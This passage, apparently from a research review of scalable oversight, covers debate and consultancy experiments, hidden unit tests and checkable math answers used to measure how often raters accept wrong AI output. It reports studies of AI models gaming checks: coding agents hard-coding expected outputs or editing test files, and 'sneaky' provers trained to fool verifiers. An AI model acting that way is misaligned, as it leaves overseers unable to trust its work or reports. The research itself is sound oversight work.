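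Khan and colleagues used the same basic design with language models as the only advocates. Their software also marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and they told judges to trust only the verified ones. Debates and consultancies ran for three rounds and up to 900 words. To make the advocates more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one a second model rated most convincing. They trained 30 people as judges and kept 21 based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, without using the answer key.

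The table gives the share of questions that human judges answered correctly.

| What the judge had | Human advocates (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | not tested | not tested | 60% |
| One advocate (consultancy) | 74% | 80% | 78% |
| Two advocates (debate) | 84% | 78% | 88% |

Debate beat consultancy when the advocates were people or the more persuasive GPT-4-Turbo, but made no clear difference with plain GPT-4. The result depended on how well each advocate could defend a wrong answer. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges sided with them 40% of the time (the false positive rate). In debates between people, the wrong answer won only 16% of the time. GPT-4 was much less convincing when it was wrong. Judges believed it in 13% of those cases, compared with 74% of the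 cases where it was right, so an opponent had few chances to stop judges from accepting a wrong answer. GPT-4 was also a weak opponent, offering about a third as much new quotation per round as human debaters.

These numbers need some qualification. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy and the GPT-4 advocates partway through the project, when the mix of participants had changed, and a gap as large as the one they found between human debate and consultancy would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Khan and colleagues' main test with people covered only 47 questions, though it collected 953 judgments. In seven smaller trials beforehand, debate beat consultancy whenever they compared the two. The 60% for judges who saw only the question comes from a separate set of 24 questions. It is above the 50% expected from guessing, so either the wording of the options helped or the small set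 happened to be easy.

Michael and colleagues also took account of how long a judge needed to reach a verdict, and scored each one by

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Declaring 50% at the start and stopping scores −1. The average was −0.89 for human debate and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, which is worse than declining to form an opinion. The charge for extra rounds explains most of the shortfall. Sessions in those three conditions averaged about four rounds, and by this measure the judges learned almost nothing per round.

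### What verified quotations do

Verifying quotations prevents the simplest kind of deception, in which an advocate makes up a different story where the wrong answer is true. This can work when the judge has never seen the real story and can't tell real quotations from invented ones. Khan and colleagues tested this with LLMs as judges. Accuracy was lowest when advocates could only argue, higher when they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. The result supports Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's objection to Wen and colleagues' reward models, which were given neither the story nor any marks showing which quotations were real.

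A genuine quotation can still mislead, because the advocate decides what to leave out. Khan and colleagues read every wrong verdict in their main test. In 74% of the wrong verdicts from consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. Judges often asked for contrary passages and received none, and they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding one or none existed. A rater with the full document could at least have searched for one.

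In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote the missing passage, so the errors have a different source. The most common problem, present in 67% of wrong verdicts, was that the advocate for the right answer chose its quotations badly. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate by quotation. QuALITY is fairly easy for judges in this respect. *L-Eval* found that a reader can answer most QuALITY questions from a few extracted paragraphs. Judges in hidden-passage experiments would probably do worse on questions about a theme that runs through a whole book.

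Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advocates were, again with LLMs as judges. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. With consultants, selecting a lone advocate's words for approval made approval a worse guide to the truth, which is the effect Wen and colleagues were looking for in RLHF. Khan and colleagues produced it by choosing among finished arguments rather than by training, so the faults in Wen and colleagues' training code don't affect this result. Because the judges were LLMs, it is only indirect evidence about people.

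### Does a hidden passage stand in for missing expertise?

Experimenters hide the passage from the judge to create an expert and a non-expert. An advocate who has read the story knows things that the judge doesn't, just as a future AI system might know more chemistry than the person checking its work. The stories are obscure fiction, so the judge can't fall back on general knowledge. The experimenter knows exactly what the judge is missing and can measure how much it matters by letting a judge read it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, an LLM rater was 48% accurate with only the question, 76% after a debate, and 92.5% with the full text, so debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between having only the question and having the full text.

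Ignorance of a short story is unusually simple, because one well-chosen sentence can often fix it, and the judge understands that sentence as well as the advocate does. But someone without expertise in chemistry may see the decisive measurement and still not understand why it is decisive. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not extend to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning skill. Khan and colleagues add that a strong model may have knowledge that it can't trace to any source a judge could check.

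Khan and colleagues' account of how they chose the design strengthens the objection. They first tried debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. On nine of ten benchmarks, GPT-4 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly. Claude 2, a weaker model, didn't benefit from judging GPT-4's debates either. They recommend hiding a text from the judge partly because debate worked in that setting and had not worked elsewhere, so the 88% shows what debate can do under favorable conditions.

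A more recent experiment used human judges but no hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and recruited people without expertise in them. By design, about half of the participants started from a mistaken general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no gain (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The advantage of two advocates over one thus doesn't depend entirely on a hidden passage. But 57.6% is far below 88%, and I would expect accuracy to be closer to the lower figure when the gap in expertise is real.

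### When the judge has only the advocates' account

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used four detective stories with known solutions to test what happens when style rather than evidence favors one side. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both models had the full story and instructions not to invent facts. The participants had not read the story, so they knew only the facts the models presented.

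Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches in one of four persuasive styles, each aimed at a known weakness in human judgment. They applied each style equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect, to separate the effect of the style from that of the truth. Across 369 participants, who each judged one debate, the rewriting shifted verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

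The shift favors whichever side uses the style, so in this design it helps the truth as often as it hurts it. The danger is in training, where a model that can gain votes through style is under less pressure to gain them by being right. But Liu and colleagues did not train any models and told theirs which style to use, so their results don't show how often such styles would emerge unprompted. They had also screened the debates beforehand, keeping a rewritten one only if it swung at least one of six language models toward the rewritten side and none away from it. An unscreened sample might have shown a smaller effect.

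Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could also have arisen because the first two stories were easier to solve.

The two figures average about 52%, hardly better than guessing. Khan and colleagues' judges did far better even though they hadn't read the source, but they were trained and selected, they had verified quotations, and their questions had answers that careful readers agreed on. Liu and colleagues had also picked the innocent suspect who looked guiltiest to readers of the original mystery. Attention to physical evidence may have helped somewhat. Of the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those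 who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But nobody assigned them that focus, so people who notice physical evidence may just be better at detective stories.

### Evidence without the verdict

If evidence helps raters and persuasion hinders them, they might do best with the evidence alone. Jain and colleagues tested this in their fact-checking study, where the source was the web rather than a single document and every rater could search it. They built an AI assistant that looked up a sentence's claims, quoted relevant passages, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. They showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 raters.

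The comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdicts were right on 60.5% of them, so a rater who copied them would do badly. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw the search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other version of the assistant reliably improved raters' accuracy.

The other versions failed because raters trusted them even when the assistant was wrong. Raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict together were right on 86% of the sentences that the assistant had judged correctly, the best result of any group. But they did significantly worse than people with no help on the sentences it had misjudged, and the two effects largely canceled out. Raters who saw only the quotations improved less where the assistant was right, to 79.3%, but did not do measurably worse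 where it was wrong. They still had to reach their own verdict, and even an assistant that draws the wrong conclusion may have found useful pages.

Jain and colleagues also showed one group two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. This prevented overreliance but did not help raters, even when one of the outputs matched a correct verdict by the assistant. In Parrish and colleagues' experiments, people could also consult the source, and they too gained from selected extracts but not from competing arguments. Debate has worked best when the judge had no other way to get the facts.

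The advantage of showing evidence did not last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters after more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made raters less accurate than they were unaided.

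## How do hidden unit tests serve as the answer key for programs?

An experimenter can check a program by running it on hidden unit tests, each of which compares the program's output for one input with the correct output. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code, whereas the gold labels in QuALITY depend on careful readers, who don't always agree. However, the tests cover only the inputs that someone chose to include.

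### How a wrong program gets past a rater

In an invented example, the task is to find the second-largest number in a list, counting repeated numbers once. A model writes this Python program, which sorts the list from smallest to largest and returns the last number but one:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
```

The rater tries three lists and gets the right answer each time. The hidden key contains a fourth list.

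| Test | Input | Correct output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's first | 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rater's second | 10, 40, 20, 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Rater's third | 5, −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Hidden | 7, 7, 3 | 3 | 7 |

The program fails whenever the largest number appears more than once. None of the rater's three lists has a repeated number, so the checks it passed don't test this case.

A little arithmetic shows how much the number of tests matters. If a program gives the wrong output for a fraction q of inputs, and a tester picks n inputs at random, then

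chance of passing every test = (1 − q)ⁿ

A program that fails on 10% of inputs has a 73% chance of passing three tests, but only a 3% chance of passing 34, the average number in Wen and colleagues' answer key. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 97% chance of passing three tests and still has a 71% chance of passing 34.

Real testers don't pick inputs at random. Wen and colleagues' raters mostly tried simple inputs, which wrong programs often handle correctly, while people who set programming problems look for inputs that are likely to expose errors. The rater's few tests therefore probably catch fewer wrong programs than the formula suggests, especially when the model was trained to pass the simplest tests, and the hidden tests probably catch more.

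A rater also has to work out each correct output without a reference solution, and can reject a correct program because their own test was wrong. In Wen and colleagues' practice round, some candidates typed inputs in the wrong format and then blamed the program.

### What APPS contains and what raters may do

The programs in that experiment were attempts at problems from APPS, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*. The dataset contains 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practice and compete, along with 131,777 tests and 232,421 human-written solutions. Just over a third of the problems are introductory exercises, such as counting the vowels in a piece of text. Half are at the level of a technical job interview, and the rest come from competitions.

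The number of tests varies from problem to problem. The 5,000 problems that Hendrycks and colleagues set aside for evaluating models have 21.2 tests each on average, but some have only two. Wen and colleagues report an average of 34, so they presumably used a selection of problems with more tests than usual.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored models by the share of tests passed and the share of problems fully solved. GPT-Neo, their best model on introductory problems, passed 14.7% of the tests but solved only 3.9% of the problems. Experiments with raters need the stricter score, which requires a program to pass every test, because the rater has to say whether the program is correct. But this score gives a program that fails in one rare case the same label as one that never works, so accepting either counts as one error.

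A program that never works can still look convincing. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example from GPT-2, another early model. Its answer to a counting problem has the factorials and remainders an expert might expect to see, but it passed none of the tests.

Wen and colleagues let raters run the code but not consult a chatbot. If raters had used one, their verdicts would have partly measured the chatbot's ability to find errors. The ban makes the experiment less like ordinary work, where programmers do consult chatbots, but it means the false positive rate measures the raters' own judgment.

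### Wrong programs that pass every hidden test

Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand whether programs that passed their hidden tests were correct. GPT-Neo had passed 12 problems that had only two tests each, and 8 of those 12 programs were wrong. On problems with three tests, 1 of the 6 passing programs was wrong. Some problems accept only "YES" or "NO", so a program that guesses at random would pass two tests a quarter of the time.

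They nevertheless put the error rate for two-test problems below 1%. The model had failed almost all of the 890 problems of this kind, and only 8 of its 886 wrong programs had passed the tests. Those 8 were fewer than 1% of the wrong programs but two-thirds of the programs that passed. When a model rarely succeeds, wrong programs can make up most of those that pass, even if the tests miss very few.

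*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) later reduced this problem by adding tests to CodeContests, a collection of competition problems. The researchers altered existing test inputs, ran 30 known correct solutions on each new input, and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. With up to 200 generated tests per problem and some filtering of the problems, the estimated share of passing programs that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%. Many programs still passed despite being too slow for the contest's time limit, a fault that neither a rater nor a key can detect with small inputs.

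HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, had a similar weakness. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced a stricter version, HumanEval+, whose extra inputs came partly from a language model and partly from altering existing inputs. According to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), HumanEval+ adds about 764 tests per problem. The new tests caught a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original ones. But a reduced set 47 times smaller, with roughly 16 tests per problem, was about as effective, so the choice of inputs matters much more than their number.

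An experimenter can measure a key's coverage by running it on programs that are known to be wrong. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) describes a collection built for this purpose, with 200 failed submissions by human contestants for each problem. Tests that pass many of these submissions are a poor key. The check is less informative about programs written by language models, whose mistakes may differ from contestants' mistakes.

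### Correct programs that fail

Hidden tests may reject correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, at least one solution that the collection itself lists as correct failed the problem's tests. Hendrycks and colleagues took a risk by assuming that their own tests never rejected a correct program, on the grounds that so many people had used the websites the tests came from.

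Some of these problems allow several valid answers, but the tests accept only one. In other cases, the test input breaks the problem's own rules, such as zero where the description specifies a positive number. The automatic alteration that made the tests stricter also produced these invalid inputs. Checking against 30 correct solutions doesn't fully prevent this, because all 30 can give the same output for a forbidden input while another correct program crashes on it.

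Adding tests improves the answer key only if someone also checks that each test is fair. Each added test could wrongly reject a correct program, and a rater who approved that program would then be counted as mistaken.

### Tests for changes to real software

The same trade-off is harder to manage outside programming puzzles. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which an AI agent reads a report of a problem in an existing software project and writes a patch to fix it. The benchmark then runs tests on the patched software.

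In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for about half of these tasks. They first wrote tests for parts of the code that the existing tests did not reach, then generated plausible but incorrect patches and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, dropping it to fifth place.

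But some of those rejections may be unfair. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined this in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, a study of 90 patches to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, and the stronger tests marked 60 as wrong and 30 as correct. Shen and colleagues then rechecked every label against written rules and changed 11:

- Seven patches marked wrong had failed over details that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message.
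- One more had failed because the test itself was broken.
- Three patches marked correct were wrong, because the researchers found an input that the official fix handled and the patch did not. No test had used that input.

This left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones. Three models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family reviewed all of them at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. These LLM raters could read the project's code and write and run their own tests, much like Wen and colleagues' human raters. The share of wrong patches they accepted ranged from 45% (Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort) to 78% (Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort). Opus rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches at any setting, so nearly all of its mistakes were accepting wrong patches.

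Those acceptance rates depend heavily on what "wrong" means. Shen and colleagues had a language model judge whether each issue required the behavior that the failing test checked. It answered yes for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches and no for 32. No person has confirmed these judgments, and the model was Opus itself, so the exact split is uncertain. But if they are roughly right, many of the acceptances counted as errors may have been reasonable. A competition problem usually states exactly what the output should be, but an issue often leaves room for several good fixes, so tests based on the official fix can measure similarity to that fix instead of correctness.

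When the rater is an LLM, its training data may already include the answer key that the experimenter withholds. Given only the text of the issues, Opus reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes, excluding lines that appeared in the issues. It reproduced every such line for 38 of 67 issues. Reviews that seemed to rely on this memory accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% for other reviews. Memory may not have caused the difference, since the patches for remembered issues could also have been harder to judge. Human raters who had worked on the project could have the same advantage.

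### When hidden tests are used to detect cheating

Researchers also use hidden tests to find out whether a model has cheated, for example by writing the expected answers into its program. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard problems and let them see and edit most of the tests. They held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. A program that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one was a possible sign of cheating.

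The hidden tests added little to an LLM rater that only read the problem and the program. On problems with sound tests, the best raters missed no known cases of cheating and raised no false alarms. The hidden tests produced both kinds of error. Some honest programs failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. In three cases, an agent's shortcut passed all the tests, including the hidden ones, without solving the problem in general.

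The comparison rests on only 12 confirmed cases, and people reviewed few programs that no detector had flagged, so the results would not include cheating that every method missed. The comparison also doesn't show that an LLM rater can replace the answer key for judging correctness. Raters can easily see a list of copied answers in a program, but an honest mistake may look like sound code, and Shen and colleagues' raters missed many such mistakes.

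Faulty tests made cheating more common. On the nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the stated rules, OpenAI's Codex wrote answers into its program 44.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the other problems. The estimate is rough because there were only nine such problems, but the incentive is clear because copying the expected output may be the only way to pass a test that rejects correct programs.

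A few tasks allow an exact key that doesn't depend on a sample of inputs. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The models could edit both their solution file and the test file. The hidden key evaluated the model's expression and checked it against the original numbers and target, which showed exactly which passes were undeserved. One model was trained to imitate examples, about 1.2% of which involved cheating, and then rewarded for passing the visible test. After this training, it cheated in 96.3% of its attempts. An exact key solves the coverage problem, but this one would be a poor test of human raters because they could do the same arithmetic themselves.

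### How well programmers judge short conditions

People may be as unreliable at checking tests as they are at checking programs. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied the closely related task of judging assertions written by a model. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. A unit test checks one input, but an assertion about a function's output can apply to every input. Some researchers have suggested that programmers could review a model's assertions instead of reading all of its code.

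Kaufman and colleagues took 26 functions from HumanEval and paired each with one correct and one incorrect assertion, both written by language models. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error for at least one valid input and output. Three of the researchers independently checked the labels. The 86 participants, two-thirds of them professional developers, were each assigned ten items in an online survey. For each item, they saw the function and its description and had to decide whether the assertion matched the function's behavior.

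| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Share judged rightly | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time when the verdict was right | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time when the verdict was wrong | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

Participants therefore accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions (the true positive rate) and 51.0% of the incorrect ones (the false positive rate), so they could tell the two apart only to some extent. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so an experimenter could not have used it to identify the wrong judgments.

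The times suggest that some participants accepted a wrong assertion before checking it thoroughly. They don't prove that more time would have helped, because people who found the fault may have spent the extra seconds confirming it. In a follow-up, ten programmers described their thinking aloud, and they often used a counterexample to confirm a suspicion they already had.

One function returned the sorted numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion looked reasonable but failed when the first list contained a shared number twice. Only 10% of participants noticed the error, while 92% recognized the correct assertion for the same function. Each assertion received only about 14 verdicts, so these figures are rough. The pattern reversed for some functions. For one that dealt with matching parentheses, participants caught the incorrect assertion 82% of the time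 but recognized the correct one only 18%.

Plain-English explanations didn't improve accuracy, even when they described the assertion exactly. Explanations that left out part of the condition led to lower accuracy than exact ones, and to higher confidence than no explanation. More experienced programmers did no better than others.

Kaufman and colleagues designed the study to test the explanations and noticed the large gap between correct and incorrect assertions only during the analysis. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but its size may be specific to these assertions, which the researchers chose partly because they were neither trivial nor very long. The rate is higher than the 29.6% for Wen and colleagues' programmers before RLHF, but the two are not directly comparable because those programmers could run the code and had different tasks.

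### Inserted and natural errors

Experimenters can get wrong programs by adding a bug to an existing program or by collecting mistakes that a model made on its own. A failed hidden test shows only that something is wrong, but when experimenters insert the bug themselves, they also know which line is wrong and why. They can then check whether a rater found the real fault or rejected the program for a bad reason.

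*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of correct and flawed solutions in five fields, including programming. Experts marked the specific errors. For some parts of the collection, the researchers prompted models to introduce flaws, which experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote. For other parts, the researchers chose solutions whose flaws were hard to detect.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, compared inserted bugs with natural ones. The researchers paid contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an LLM critic, a model that comments on possible faults, missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT's ordinary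 training data, where a rater had given the code a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average than the natural ones. At least part of the difference comes from how McAleese and colleagues collected the two sets. Contractors had tried to hide the inserted bugs, and the natural set included only bugs that someone had already caught. The natural set therefore left out the errors that raters had overlooked, which matter most for an experiment on false positives.

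Another result suggests that raters overlook many errors. McAleese and colleagues took answers that one contractor had rated "flawless" but in which their critic then reported a problem. Contractors who reviewed these answers with the critic's comments found a substantial fault in 24% of them. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without comments, they found one in only 6%. The comparison isn't exact, because the critic had selected the first group and could have persuaded reviewers of faults that weren't there. Also, most of these answers were not code.

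Inserted bugs can be easier to find than natural ones if the edit clashes with the code around it. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training models to recognize edited code. Small models struggled, so the edits probably left no obvious trace. But inserted and natural bugs still differed in kind, and their critic, trained mostly on inserted bugs, tended to miss types of error that were rare among them. A rater's success on inserted bugs could likewise be a poor guide to how well the rater finds a model's own mistakes.

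Even the exact label establishes only that the inserted bug is there. The original program may contain another fault that nobody has noticed, so the unedited version may be wrongly labeled correct.

A model writes programs in its usual way, and hidden tests label each one as passing or failing, so researchers can study natural errors even if no person has found them. Using hard competition problems, McAleese and colleagues paired a program that passed the tests with one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the passing one without running either. Accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and an LLM critic's comments didn't help significantly. The contractors knew that exactly one program in each pair passed, so the experiment measured their ability to compare programs and could not give a false positive rate.

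McAleese and colleagues had to generate many attempts to find passing programs for problems this hard. More attempts also give wrong programs more chances to pass a weak set of tests, as happened when GPT-Neo attempted hundreds of problems with only two tests each. Experimenters therefore have to check passing programs more carefully when the problems are harder for the model.

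## What do checkable math answers verify, and what do they miss?

Math problems with a single numerical answer have the simplest answer key. A program compares the model's final answer with a stored one, so the experimenter doesn't need careful readers or well-chosen test inputs. But the program checks only the final answer, while the rater often judges the whole solution.

### Comparing final answers

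Researchers often take their problems from two collections, GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that need only arithmetic. MATH contains competition problems in subjects such as algebra, geometry and number theory. Some studies use MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems.

The program has to recognize the same value in different forms. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a program first removed spaces, commas and dollar signs and looked for an exact match. If it found none, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 extracted the answer and judged whether it was mathematically equivalent to the stored one, as 1/2 is to 0.5. Exact matching alone would mark some right answers as wrong.

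A model that guesses at an open-ended number will rarely be right, whereas a guess between QuALITY's two options is right half the time. A matching math answer is therefore fairly good evidence, though not proof, that the working was sound.

### When the rater can solve the problem

A math problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a QuALITY question also requires the passage. A rater who knows enough math can therefore ignore the model's explanation, solve the problem and compare answers. High accuracy may then show only that the problems were easy for the raters. Measuring what the explanation adds requires a baseline in which raters see the problem and the model's final answer but no explanation.

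Zhu and colleagues included this baseline in a small human study. They chose 40 answers to medium-difficulty MATH500 problems, half right and half wrong, and recruited 19 university students. Each student judged eight answers without the model's explanation and eight with it, and never saw the same problem twice. The students had three minutes per answer, with a cutoff at four, and could not use scratch paper or a calculator.

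The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the explanation, so there is no evidence that the explanations helped them check the math. Without the answer-only baseline, the 80.9% might have been mistaken for such evidence.

The sample is too small, though, to show whether explanations helped, hurt or made no difference. The students gave about 290 verdicts, or roughly 145 in each condition. If every verdict were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of an explanation would run from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 6. The true uncertainty is larger, because each student gave several verdicts and each problem received several.

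The students had also passed a screening test in which they checked model solutions to similar problems. An explanation may matter more to people who couldn't solve the problem themselves, and the study included few such people, if any.

### A score that balances four cases

Overall accuracy can make a careless rater look good. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is 90% accurate. Zhu and colleagues therefore sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the explanation. They measure how often the rater is correct with the explanation in each group, then average the four percentages with equal weight.

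In this invented example, a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

| Answer | Verdict without the explanation | Number of answers | Judged correctly with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 60 | 57 (95%) |
| Right | Mistaken | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Wrong | Correct | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Wrong | Mistaken | 10 | 3 (30%) |

balanced score = (95 + 80 + 70 + 30) / 4 = 68.75%

The explanations raised the rater's overall accuracy from 70% to 83%, but only because the rater accepted more right answers. The rater caught 10 of the 20 wrong answers both with and without the explanations. Wrong answers make up a fifth of the total but count for half of the balanced score, so the balanced score is much lower than the accuracy figure.

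A rater who accepts everything scores 50%, with the four percentages at 100, 100, 0 and 0. A rater who never changes a verdict after seeing the explanation also scores 50%, with percentages of 100, 0, 100 and 0, however accurate the verdicts are. The score therefore measures whether explanations correct a rater's mistakes without causing new ones, and readers need the four percentages to interpret it.

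The score also becomes unreliable when a model makes few mistakes. Zhu and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each collection and found that more accurate models tended to have lower balanced scores. But DeepSeek-V3 was right on 98.5% of the MATH500 questions, so half of its score depended on about three wrong answers.

### Preference training and wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues replaced the human raters with LLMs and used the score to track two small models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through training. The models first learned by imitating examples, then went through direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The table gives percentages before and after this preference training.

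| | Tulu, GSM8K | OLMo, GSM8K | Tulu, MATH500 | OLMo, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 65.9 → 82.2 | 61.4 → 74.9 | 30.6 → 45.1 | 22.2 → 31.7 |
| Balanced score | 85.4 → 82.3 | 79.9 → 78.2 | 75.5 → 77.9 | 71.9 → 77.3 |
| Wrong answers caught, if missed without the explanation | 71.7 → 60.2 | 61.2 → 57.4 | 62.6 → 60.2 | 71.3 → 71.7 |
| Wrong answers caught, if also caught without it | 87.2 → 82.4 | 85.7 → 80.8 | 89.9 → 84.7 | 92.4 → 88.6 |

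Wrong answers became harder to spot in seven of the eight comparisons in the last two rows. The balanced score still rose on MATH500 because the explanations of right answers also became more convincing. Anyone who looked only at the balanced score would miss the decline in error detection there.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training hid mistakes by making the explanations more fluent. That is plausible, but the models also answered more questions correctly after the training, so their remaining mistakes were probably on harder problems. Unlike Wen and colleagues, they did not limit the comparison to questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, and sorting answers by the verdict given without an explanation only partly controls for difficulty.

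The researchers also tried to make errors easier to see by rewriting the explanations. Numbered steps, a more formal style and simpler language changed only the presentation, and each lowered the balanced score on GSM8K. In another rewrite, a model gave the raters new information by comparing the solution with other attempts at the same problem and then pointing out doubtful steps. This raised the balanced score for all three models tested, on both GSM8K and MATH500.

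### Correct solutions that people can't follow

A model's solutions can become harder to check even if nobody trains it on human approval. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math and rewarded it only for reaching the right final answer. The model became more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible.

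Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to judge solutions from different stages of training. The researchers gave them 45 seconds per solution, with no scratch paper or calculator, and told them they didn't need to solve the problems themselves. Each rater saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage. Across 15,983 verdicts, the raters were slower and less accurate on the trained model's solutions, especially for problems the model often got wrong. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that the raters made nearly twice as many errors.

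This model had no incentive to please or mislead anyone, since only the answer key determined its reward. It also had no incentive to be readable. Kirchner and colleagues tried to supply one with a method they call checkability training, which repeats two steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A much larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that do so.

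In the next round, a new verifier learns from the earlier solutions, including the sneaky ones, so earlier tricks tend to stop working. By the end, the model was right more often, and raters judged its helpful solutions as accurately as they had judged the original model's. But correctness improved only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a 2026 follow-up, proposes to avoid this shortfall by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form.

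The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. In a pilot, ten raters became less accurate at judging them in later rounds. But the raters saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could have caused the decline. The pilot also tested a model trained only to convince the verifier, a setup closer to ordinary RLHF. Raters' accuracy on its solutions did not change significantly, though a pilot this small could easily have missed a change.

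The main experiment doesn't establish how much the solutions helped, because it had no group that saw only the final answers. Its results also give only overall accuracy, without separate rates for right and wrong solutions. The missing rates matter because the key covered only the final answer, while the instructions asked raters to judge the whole solution. A rater who rejected an unintelligible solution with a right answer had arguably followed the instructions, but the verdict would count as a mistake under the key.

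### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A right answer can come from an invalid method. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. The same method, crossing out the threes in 13/39, gives 1/9, but the correct value is 1/3.

Language models make similar errors. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model that set up the wrong equation, solved it to get −827, and then gave the correct answer, 73, in the next step. In another case, the problem asked for the sum of two numbers. The model found the wrong pair, but the sum was still correct because 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 both equal 29. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, list other common faults, including assuming the conclusion, testing a few small cases instead of proving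 the general one, and inventing theorems.

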